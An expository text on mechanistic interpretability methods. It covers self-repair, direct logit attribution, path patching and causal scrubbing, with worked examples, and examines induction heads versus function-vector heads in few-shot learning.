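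In other models, both processes seem to occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, the backups tended to contribute more, while the heads that normally reduce the score of a copied word did so less, and had almost stopped by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups did not produce the same response, so the backups don't simply react to losing direct input from those heads.

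Even the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit change their role. They help when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the whole circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. A single number can't describe a component's importance, because that importance depends on which other components are working.

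### Direct contribution and total effect

A head can affect the prediction directly, when its output goes through the residual stream to the unembedding, and indirectly, by changing what later components write. Ablation normally measures the total effect. Researchers often estimate the direct effect with direct logit attribution, which multiplies the head's output by the unembedding to show which words the head appears to promote. The name movers have a large direct effect but a small total effect, which is a sign of self-repair.

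The direct effect can also be misleading, because it assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample from GELU-4L, a small four-layer model, using 300 samples of its training text. The output of head L0H2, in the first layer, remains almost intact through the second layer. In the third, six of the eight heads write roughly the negative of that output, removing about 91 percent of it.

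To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from the heads' value inputs and left everything else unchanged. After the third layer, 91 percent of L0H2's output remained, compared with 12 percent in a normal run. This intervention changes only one piece of information at one input, so it shows convincingly that the later heads use L0H2's output to erase it.

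Much of what the later heads seem to contribute is the removal of something that L0H2 wrote earlier. On average, this erasure cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent effect on the choice between the model's two most likely words. Someone looking only at direct contributions would see L0H2 promoting certain words and the later heads opposing them, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two contributions.

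Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts to expose the error. In one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct attribution gives L0H2 part of the credit. When they fed L0H2 unrelated text, its apparent contribution to "bottom" stayed the same, while the same change greatly altered the contributions of the four other heads they tried. L0H2 therefore can't be using the words "cupboard" or "top" to predict "bottom". The test alone doesn't rule out an effect from L0H2, since a constant push towards "bottom" could still matter, but the later heads remove most of that push.

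This example comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't know how common such erasure is. They recommend also using activation patching to measure the total effect. This can't replace measuring the direct effect, because in the indirect-object circuit the total effect is the misleading one.

### Prompts that the stated algorithm cannot handle

The proposed algorithm for the indirect-object task removes any name that occurs twice, so it should fail if both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this on the full model by adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again. The margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the margin was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name 0.4 percent of the time. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but the algorithm doesn't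 explain why the model was still right more than three quarters of the time when both names were repeated.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit as well as the model, using 200 prompts of each kind, including some that mentioned "Mary" three times.

| Prompt | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit as a share of the model |
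|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does well on prompts where its algorithm gives no answer, and much better than the model it is supposed to explain. This result comes from the way researchers test circuits and does not show that the circuit is more general than previously thought.

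In the claimed circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the duplicate-token heads. The original prompts had no second "Mary", so nobody had found a path from that token to these heads. Researchers test the circuit by ablating every path outside it, so the heads can't access the repetition of "Mary". The circuit then steers the name movers away from "John", as usual, and gets the right answer. In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

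Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit again, using the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads as in the original explanation, but also connections it had missed, ten from the second "Mary" and another ten from the third. With these connections, the circuit's margin fell to 1.62 for two mentions and 0.97 for three, or 77 and 79 percent of the model's own margin. How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. L2H2, one of the previous-token heads, tends to attend to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". The evidence is mostly from attention patterns, so it only suggests where the choice might happen.

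## Path patching and causal scrubbing

The original account of the indirect-object circuit included the right heads but missed some of their connections. Such gaps are easy to miss when testing whole components, because every later component can read what an earlier one writes. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head L4H11 has 261 possible readers: the query, key and value inputs of 84 later heads, eight MLP layers and the unembedding. Replacing the head's output changes all of these inputs. The K-composition account requires the head to act through the keys of induction heads. If the model stops copying after the replacement, the head matters, but its effect may travel by another path.

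The same problem can make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing copying circuits in the Pythia models. The first keeps every outgoing connection of any component that is the source of a connection in the circuit, and the second keeps only the connections in the circuit. The first gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A circuit can therefore pass a test of its components even when most of the accuracy depends on connections outside the circuit.

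### Path patching step by step

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned a technique that Wang and colleagues had used on pairs of heads into a general test. A hypothesis here is a list of the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour. The test then works like this:

1. Draw the model's computation as a graph and mark the listed paths.
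2. Wherever several components read the same value, give each reader its own copy of that value and of everything that went into it. Every path now starts from its own copy of the input.
3. Feed the reference input to the copies on the listed paths and the counterfactual input to all the other copies.
4. Compare the output with the model's ordinary output on the reference input.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

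If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the copying step with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, where each layer adds its output to its input. Written out with a separate copy of $x$ for each path, the network computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0 .$$

The copy $x_3$ passes through both layers, $x_2$ only through $f_1$, $x_1$ only through $f_0$, and $x_0$ through neither. For example, suppose $f_0$ squares its input and $f_1$ returns its input or 3, whichever is smaller. The reference input is 2 and the counterfactual input is 1.

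| Copies that get the counterfactual | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(4 + 2, 3) + 4 + 2 | 9 |
| $x_3$ | min(1 + 2, 3) + 4 + 2 | 9 |
| $x_1$ | min(4 + 2, 3) + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | min(1 + 2, 3) + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| All | min(1 + 1, 3) + 1 + 1 | 4 |

Changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together is the same as patching the whole output of $f_0$, and it lowers the result from 9 to 6. Changing $x_3$ alone doesn't change the result. For this pair of inputs, the entire drop comes from the path that skips $f_1$. A researcher who ran only the full patch might take the drop as evidence that $f_1$ relies on what $f_0$ computes.

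Each additional layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which makes about 17 million paths even before we distinguish heads or positions. Because every path gets one of only two inputs, a program can compute each shared value once and reuse it instead of building all these copies.

A researcher could also pick a different counterfactual for each unlisted path, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same one for all of them. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one takes their average. With a shared counterfactual, the average is a value that the model would produce on a real text, whereas three different counterfactuals give a mixture that may never occur. Using the same counterfactual also lets two unlisted paths cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$, the path through $f_0$ and the path around it each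 matter, but changing both together has almost no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept leaving such pairs out of an explanation, provided that the explanation covers only the kind of text they tested.

To test a single connection, such as the one from L4H11 to an induction head's key, it is enough to edit what that key reads. If $x$ is the residual stream at the key's position, and $m(r)$ and $m(c)$ are what L4H11 writes there on the reference and counterfactual inputs, the key reads

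$$x - m(r) + m(c)$$

while every other component still receives $m(r)$ from L4H11 directly.

### Scoring a hypothesis

No short list of paths reproduces a trained model exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. Let $G(r)$ be the model's output on the reference input $r$, and let $G_H(r,c)$ be the output when the listed paths get $r$ and all the others get the counterfactual $c$. With $\delta$ for the size of the difference between two outputs, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the average unexplained effect (AUE) and the average total effect (ATE) as

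$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(r),\,G_H(r,c))\big], \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(r),\,G(c))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of inputs. The proportion explained is $1 - \text{AUE}/\text{ATE}$.

The hypothesis that every path except $x_3$ matters can be tested with two counterfactuals, 1 and 0. The output stays at 9 with the first and falls to min(0 + 2, 3) + 4 + 2 = 8 with the second, so the AUE is 0.5. Replacing the whole input gives 4 and 0 instead of 9, so the ATE is the average of 5 and 9, or 7. The hypothesis therefore explains about 93 percent of the total effect.

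A score of 0 means that the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters, and scores can be negative. High scores can mislead when a model is usually right and very confident, because its loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) becomes very large when it gets the wrong input. Suppose the loss is normally 0.1 and rises to 10 with the counterfactual. A hypothesis that raises it to 1 still explains 91 percent, although the loss is ten times what it was. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by a smaller quantity in such cases, such as the loss from guessing uniformly.

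Some researchers average the loss over all texts before comparing the patched model with the original. Improvements on some texts can then hide damage on others.

Suppose a model sees two random bits and should answer 1 if they differ, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. Someone proposes that it uses only the second bit, and tests this by replacing the first bit with a random one. The model is still right half the time, so the average loss doesn't change and a completely false hypothesis passes. If we compare the losses input by input, they differ in half the cases. The AUE and the ATE are both 0.5, and the proportion explained is 0.

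This can also happen to a model that does much better than chance. Suppose a model adds a price and a delivery fee of 1 or 3 dollars, both equally common, and always gives a total that is 2 dollars too high. To test the hypothesis that the model ignores the fee, we swap in a random fee. Half the time, this changes nothing. In a quarter of cases the total is now 4 dollars too high, and in another quarter it is exactly right. The average error is still 2 dollars, but the error in each case moves up or down by an average of 1 dollar. Both models make mistakes, so a patch can improve some of their answers.

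Averaging first can be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger and, equally often, which is smaller. A component that simply favours common animal names helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its effects cancel in the average. A researcher interested in animal facts may want that. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that the score Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit compares averages. The circuit's 87 percent score could therefore hide errors in both directions.

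### Choosing the counterfactual

In the two-layer example, the path through both layers had no effect when the counterfactual was 1 and a small effect when it was 0. Patching can only reveal a dependence on something that differs between the original and counterfactual inputs, so the choice of counterfactual determines which dependencies the experiment can detect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a number larger than N, though not hugely larger, and it favours round numbers. To find the heads in GPT-2 small that use N, they gave all paths through each of the 144 heads, one head at a time, a prompt with a different number. They also tested adding random noise to the number instead. The table shows how often the model then continued with a number, compared with 88.1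 percent normally.

| Heads changed | With noise | With another number |
|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The two heads look relevant in one column and irrelevant in the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that both heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but swapping in another number preserves it. So the noise tests whether the heads help the model continue with any number at all, and the swap tests whether they help it choose which number.

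Other figures from the experiment fit this reading. Noise in L5H6 changed the model's overall prediction about twice as much as another number did, but changed its preferences among numbers slightly less. The last row of the table serves as a check. Because the final token is the hyphen, N can affect the prediction only through attention heads, so replacing all of them is equivalent to running the model on the other number.

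The evidence that these two heads recognise numbers is still weak, because a noisy embedding resembles no real token and the heads might just respond badly to that. Replacing the number with an ordinary word would be a better test. The swap tests a different question and gives clearer results. Keeping only L9H1 and L8H8 explained 72.8 percent of the effect, and keeping eight heads explained 98 percent.

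Multiple-choice questions offer a similar choice of counterfactual, because a model has to work out the right answer and then name its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one counterfactual that swaps the letter of the right answer and another that swaps its content. A head that only passes on the letter should matter when the letter is swapped but may not matter when the content is. Both results would be correct, but "this head is important for multiple choice" would summarize either one poorly because it omits which swap was tested.

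### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which paths matter, but not what information they carry. Each path listed in the hypothesis receives the complete reference input, so the result doesn't depend on whether the researcher has described the path's information correctly. Causal scrubbing also tests that description. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about the information at every part of a model.

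Causal scrubbing requires a researcher to state a hypothesis about what each important component computes. If that computation gives the same result on two inputs, they count as equivalent, and swapping the component's output between them should not hurt the model's performance. The method makes these swaps throughout the model in a single run, choosing at random from all those the hypothesis permits, and then measures how well the model still performs.

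Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post that introduced the method, has an example with three numbers. The model should answer "yes" if the first or the second number is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Another component, C, and the third number are irrelevant. For the reference input (5, 6, 7), one run could go as follows:

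1. D should give "yes", so pick another input where the answer is "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A should give "yes" and B "no". For A, pick an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 5).
3. A should need only the 4, so take the other two numbers it receives from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the 3.
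4. Give C a random input.
5. Compute D from these values and check whether the model still answers "yes".

Suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 4. It gives "no" for the 4, B also gives "no", and the model gets the answer wrong. Path patching would miss this mistake because it would leave the original 5 on the path to A, and A would give "yes" as expected. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, with no claim about which inputs are equivalent.

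Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Earlier work had led to three claims: (1) three heads send the important information to the output, (2) two of those heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equally many of both kinds, and (3) the third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On a scale where 100 percent is the model's normal loss and 0 percent is its loss with the answers shuffled, claims 1 and 2 together scored 88 percent, and claims 1 and 3 together scored 84 percent. All three claims together scored 72 percent, in runs that combined values from up to 51 different inputs.

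The lower score doesn't make the complete account worse than the partial ones. A more specific hypothesis permits more exchanges, and each additional exchange can expose a mistake.

### What failing and passing show

When a hypothesis fails, at least one exchange it permits affects the model's output. The hypothesis may be missing a path, or a component may compute something slightly different from its description. Two components may also need values from the same text when the test supplied them from different texts. A failure doesn't show which of these happened, and it doesn't show that the listed components play no part. To narrow down the cause, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take one reference text, try many counterfactuals, and mark the words where the patched model's loss is higher or lower than the original's.

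The size of a failure is harder to interpret. One of the creators of causal scrubbing later commented on the post that they had thought they understood the scores but were "actually pretty confused" about them. A score of 50 percent might mean that the explanation is nearly right and lacks a few minor factors, or that it is basically wrong. The commenter proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

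Causal scrubbing is a demanding test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models with few non-zero weights, which should make their circuits unusually easy to read. The circuits were still not fully faithful by this standard, and in early results one of causal scrubbing's two conditions alone was much harder to meet than a test with mean ablation.

A hypothesis can pass these tests by being vague, so passing is weaker evidence than it sounds. For example, the hypothesis that every path matters always scores 100 percent. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many paths the hypothesis includes.

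A hypothesis can also pass while leaving out components that contribute to the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. If there are seven, any four are enough to reproduce the result, so an explanation that includes only four has an AUE of zero. Leaving out components that oppose the behaviour can even raise a score. Redwood Research mentions the negative name movers, which lower the scores of names. Omitting them makes the rest of the circuit look more effective, which can compensate for other omissions.

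Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two descriptions that group the inputs in the same way. In the example with three numbers, the claim that a component responds to numbers up to 3 passes as easily as the claim that it responds to numbers above 3. If the recipient were always the first name in a set of sentences, "the first name" and "the name that occurs once" would permit the same exchanges, so no test on those sentences could decide between them. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add claims to a hypothesis to see whether a more specific version fails.

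An average can hide a group of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the inputs where a hypothesis holds from those where it fails, and look for what distinguishes them. In a toy logic task, they built a correct hypothesis from scratch by repeating this several times.

### Making the tests cheaper

Testing every connection in a model takes many runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues describe a search program called ACDC that starts at the output and works backwards. It path-patches each connection, discards those whose effect is below a threshold, and then examines what feeds the rest. On GPT-2 Large, the search took about five hours for a single prompt, according to *Query Circuits* (2025).

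Causal scrubbing can require even more computation. It revisits a component once for every path from that component to the output, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The most common shortcut is to estimate the effects with gradients, which took less than ten seconds in the same comparison. A gradient tells us how fast the score changes when a component's input changes slightly. One pass forwards and one backwards through the model give the gradients for all components. The estimated effect of a connection is then

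$$\text{effect} \approx \big(m(c) - m(r)\big)\cdot \nabla Y ,$$

where $m$ is what the sending component writes and $\nabla Y$ is the gradient of the score at the receiving component's input.

This estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which is false in the two-layer example. On the reference input, $f_1$ receives 6, and its output is constant for inputs above 3. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect of $x_3$ is zero for every counterfactual, but the true effect is −1 when the counterfactual is 0.

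*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a popular variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With many such points, it gives about −2.6 in the example. It detects the connection but overstates its effect because it moves the whole input rather than only $x_3$.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from how later layers respond to a patch. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched component's own function made the estimates worse than no correction. They propose estimating every component's effect with little compute, flagging the estimates that look unreliable, and correcting those with the curvature of the whole network. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. It would also help in the two-layer example, where the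 curvature at the starting point is zero, so a one-step correction still gives zero but five steps give −0.8.

Another option is to measure some effects exactly and use them to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the typical error, which reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same effort to check the largest estimates. This works for single components, but they warn that accurate individual effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many components change together.

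Researchers can also path-patch fewer components. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first removes heads that seem dispensable, judging by their weights and activations. This eliminates 56 percent of heads on average, and path patching the rest takes 60 to 93 percent less computation than path patching the whole model. However, the first step also removes some important heads. On the indirect-object task, the faster method found 18 of the 21 heads that ordinary path patching found in GPT-2 small, but only 92 of 193 in GPT-2 Large. The circuit's performance in GPT-2 Large dropped from 93 to 68 percent.

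Researchers can also reduce the number of prompts. A standard bound requires 738 runs to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and it holds only if the researcher fixes that number in advance. People often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid even when people do this. A version that accounts for variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler one. The guarantee covers only the inputs and interventions the researcher declared at the start.

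*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that uses no patching. It runs the model once, holds the attention weights and MLP activations fixed, and traces contributions back from the prediction. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to establish three connections in the indirect-object task, and UNPACK ranked the heads behind them near the top in at least 95 percent of cases. But UNPACK measures a component's contribution rather than its use. First-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including matched prompts without a repeated name. The credit given to the real circuit's heads fell sharply on those matched prompts, so telling the two groups apart still required a counterfactual.

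## Induction heads: a simple account put to the test

Researchers have used both causal scrubbing and path patching to test the K-composition account of copying. In its simplest form, the account makes three claims about what an induction head reads. For the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they are:

- The query, at the second "cat", holds only the current token.
- The key, at "sat", holds only the output of the previous-token head, which marks "sat" as preceded by "cat".
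- The value, at "sat", holds only the token "sat".

This account passes the access check, and the word "only" lets researchers test whether a trained model works this way. If the query contains only the current token, they can replace everything else that feeds into the query, and the model should still copy as well as before.

### Three claims, tested separately and together

The group that developed causal scrubbing tried this on a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Attention maps pointed to two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6 (the layer comes first, counting from zero), and a previous-token head, 0.0, in the first. The group scored only the predictions that follow tokens chosen because copying tends to predict what comes after them better than ordinary word statistics do.

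On these predictions, the model's average loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text and the rest of the model ran on the correct one, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the benefit of the induction heads. A hypothesis's score is the share of this benefit that remains when everything irrelevant under that hypothesis comes from the unrelated text.

The claim about the value scored 90 percent, the claim about the key 79 percent, and the claim about the query only 51 percent. All three together scored 35 percent, so about two thirds of the benefit depends on something the simple account leaves out.

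The researchers then relaxed the account in steps to find out what was missing.

| What the induction heads may read | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Step 1: also what other first-layer heads write about the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Step 2: also the last three tokens, in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
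| Step 3: also the full output of the previous-token head and three others, in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Step 4: as in step 2, but treating those three heads as reading only their own position, in queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Step 1 adds no new tokens. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so at "cat" they write a transformed copy of "cat" into the residual stream. The induction heads probably learned to read the token together with these copies. The query still depends only on the current token, but the token reaches it by several routes. The simple account included only one of them, and adding the others raises the query's score from 51 to 76 percent.

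Step 2 does add information. With the last three tokens, a head can match "The cat" instead of just "cat", which helps if the text also contains "a cat slept".

The rest of the gap came mostly from first-layer heads whose attention depends on the text. In one example, head 0.2 attended from the last "Democratic" in a passage to itself and to every earlier "Democratic". In this model, a first-layer value depends only on the token, so every copy of "Democratic" supplies the same value. The output is therefore the same as if the head had attended only to itself, although an attention map might suggest that it was collecting information from the earlier copies. Replacing its attention weights with those from an unrelated text changes the output, because the weights then fall on other words.

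Step 3 avoids the problem by leaving these heads alone, which gives the highest score but explains little about what they do. Step 4 instead claims that the three heads might as well read only their own position. The score drops by only five points, and the hypothesis is much more informative.

The previous-token head sometimes departs from its usual behaviour. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". When the researchers allowed for a few such cases, the score rose from 86 to 89 percent.

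In every row of the table, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured score was 0.35. We would expect this if each restriction removed its own share of the benefit the others left. Because the scores roughly multiply, three fairly good partial explanations can combine into a poor complete one.

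### Path patching finds a second job

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the same account with path patching. They appear to have used the same model, since the design and training text match, and the induction and previous-token heads have the same numbers. The two experiments therefore don't show that the results carry over to other models.

The simple account explained 28.2 percent of the effect. Tested separately, the claim about the value explained 64.1 percent, the claim about the key 53.3 percent and the claim about the query 48.7 percent. Letting the induction heads read what all the first-layer heads write about the same tokens raised the total to 48.6 percent. The scores for the value and the query improved a lot, but the score for the key hardly changed. Allowing the last three tokens in queries and keys raised the total to 55.2 percent.

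To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual words in a news article about the musician Jon Batiste. The restricted model tended to do worse on tokens that had already appeared, such as "Bat" and "Newport", even where the preceding words didn't match. They concluded that head 1.5 also does something they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens likely to come up again, such as names, and makes the model more likely to repeat them.

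Parroting requires the head's key to hold the token at its own position. The simple account leaves this out because induction depends on the previous token. Adding the missing paths to head 1.5's key raised the score to 73.5 percent.

The hypothesis without these paths also did better where induction was useful. From the errors that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report, it explained about 76 percent of the effect on tokens chosen for induction, but 46 percent on less common tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. (The same calculation gives 44 percent for the full text instead of 55.2, so these figures probably use a different baseline.)

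### Why the two sets of percentages are not comparable

The experiments measured different things, so we can't conclude from 35 and 28.2 percent that the two methods roughly agree, or from 86 and 73.5 percent that causal scrubbing led to the better explanation.

Causal scrubbing compared average losses, which can hide errors, while path patching used the absolute change in loss for each token. For example, the article about Batiste mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk", so a patched model that is worse at induction does better. This improvement would raise the causal scrubbing score but lower the path patching score.

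The experiments also covered different text. Causal scrubbing was tested only on predictions where copying was likely to help, while path patching was tested on every token, so head 1.5's parroting had much more effect on the path patching result. Both experiments define zero as the result when the induction heads run on an unrelated text, but this corresponds to a rise of 0.053 in average loss for causal scrubbing and an average absolute change of 0.702 for path patching.

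The starting hypotheses also differed slightly. The one in causal scrubbing allowed the previous-token head to pass on only the token just before, while the one in path patching allowed it to use any earlier token. The stricter claim about the key scored higher, 79 percent against 53.3 percent, which shows how much the measure and the choice of text affect the score.

Scores are comparable within each experiment, and the two experiments support similar conclusions. The simple account identifies real parts of the mechanism, but it omits other first-layer heads that pass on the same tokens, as well as the earlier tokens that allow longer matches. An access check could have listed these routes, but it could not have shown that the model uses them.

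### Other versions of the mechanism

Larger models also combine several ways of matching. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". This is partly because a feature for "Mary" in the query matches a feature for "the token after *Mary*" in the key, as in the simple account. The heads also independently match names of aunts and uncles and tend to attend to names in general, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Removing only the information about the preceding token would leave these other two sources of attention in place.

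Some models may not rely on K-composition at all. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that use Q-composition. The query of such a head must contain the position of the first "cat", so the claim that the query holds only the current token would fail completely, even though the head copies text as an ordinary induction head does.

### The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning

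A much larger claim is that induction heads explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo" without any change to its weights. An induction head could help by finding earlier cases that resemble the current one, but it can't produce "Cairo" by literal copying because the word isn't in the prompt.

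In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that models predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, which later researchers call the token-loss difference. They preferred this measure to accuracy on particular few-shot tasks because it is more general, and they assumed that the two are correlated on average.

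Much of their evidence concerned timing. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 typically means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither the rise nor the heads unless the researchers gave the models' keys access to the previous token, as described earlier.

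Ablations gave stronger evidence, but only for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference disappeared. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in a translation. Another worked on lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but they show only what the heads attend to and promote, not how much the model depends on them.

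Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large ones. They also suggested an alternative explanation for the timing. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms appear together.

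The token-loss difference may also be a poor measure of few-shot learning. After the early jump, it was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the one with 13 billion parameters, even though larger models are usually much better at few-shot tasks.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

A later rival explanation is based on heads that write a compact code for the task, called a function vector, at the end of the prompt. When researchers extract this vector from prompts about capitals and add it to the residual stream on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still names the capital.

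Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores.

As before, the induction score is the average attention a head gives to the token it should copy. The sequences here are 50 random tokens repeated once.

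The function-vector score comes from an intervention. Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, which makes the examples useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar h$ the average output of head $h$, the score is

$$S(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

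In words, it measures how much the head's usual output helps the model to recover the right answer.

They counted the top 2 percent of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in four of the models, the top 2 percent is only one to three heads, so finding no overlap there is weak evidence that the groups are distinct. In Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, it is about 20. Heads that score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

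This correlation matters when interpreting ablations. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. However, some of the induction heads they removed also had high function-vector scores.

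They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

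By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 work therefore comes from treating two different measures as one. Olsson and colleagues' ablations may support the right conclusion about the token-loss difference while providing little evidence about few-shot learning.

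The results also help explain why other ablation studies reached a different conclusion. Crosbie and Shutova (2025), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that the induction mechanism is essential for this kind of learning. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar drop in accuracy when they removed induction heads without separating the two groups, and they suspect that earlier studies credited induction heads with the effect of something closer to a function vector.

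### What the separation leaves open

The comparison is not quite fair to induction heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their attention pattern on random tokens but chose function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks. They used separate tasks for the final test, which keeps them from choosing heads that suit only the test tasks. But heads selected for helping with one set of few-shot tasks are still likely to matter for another.

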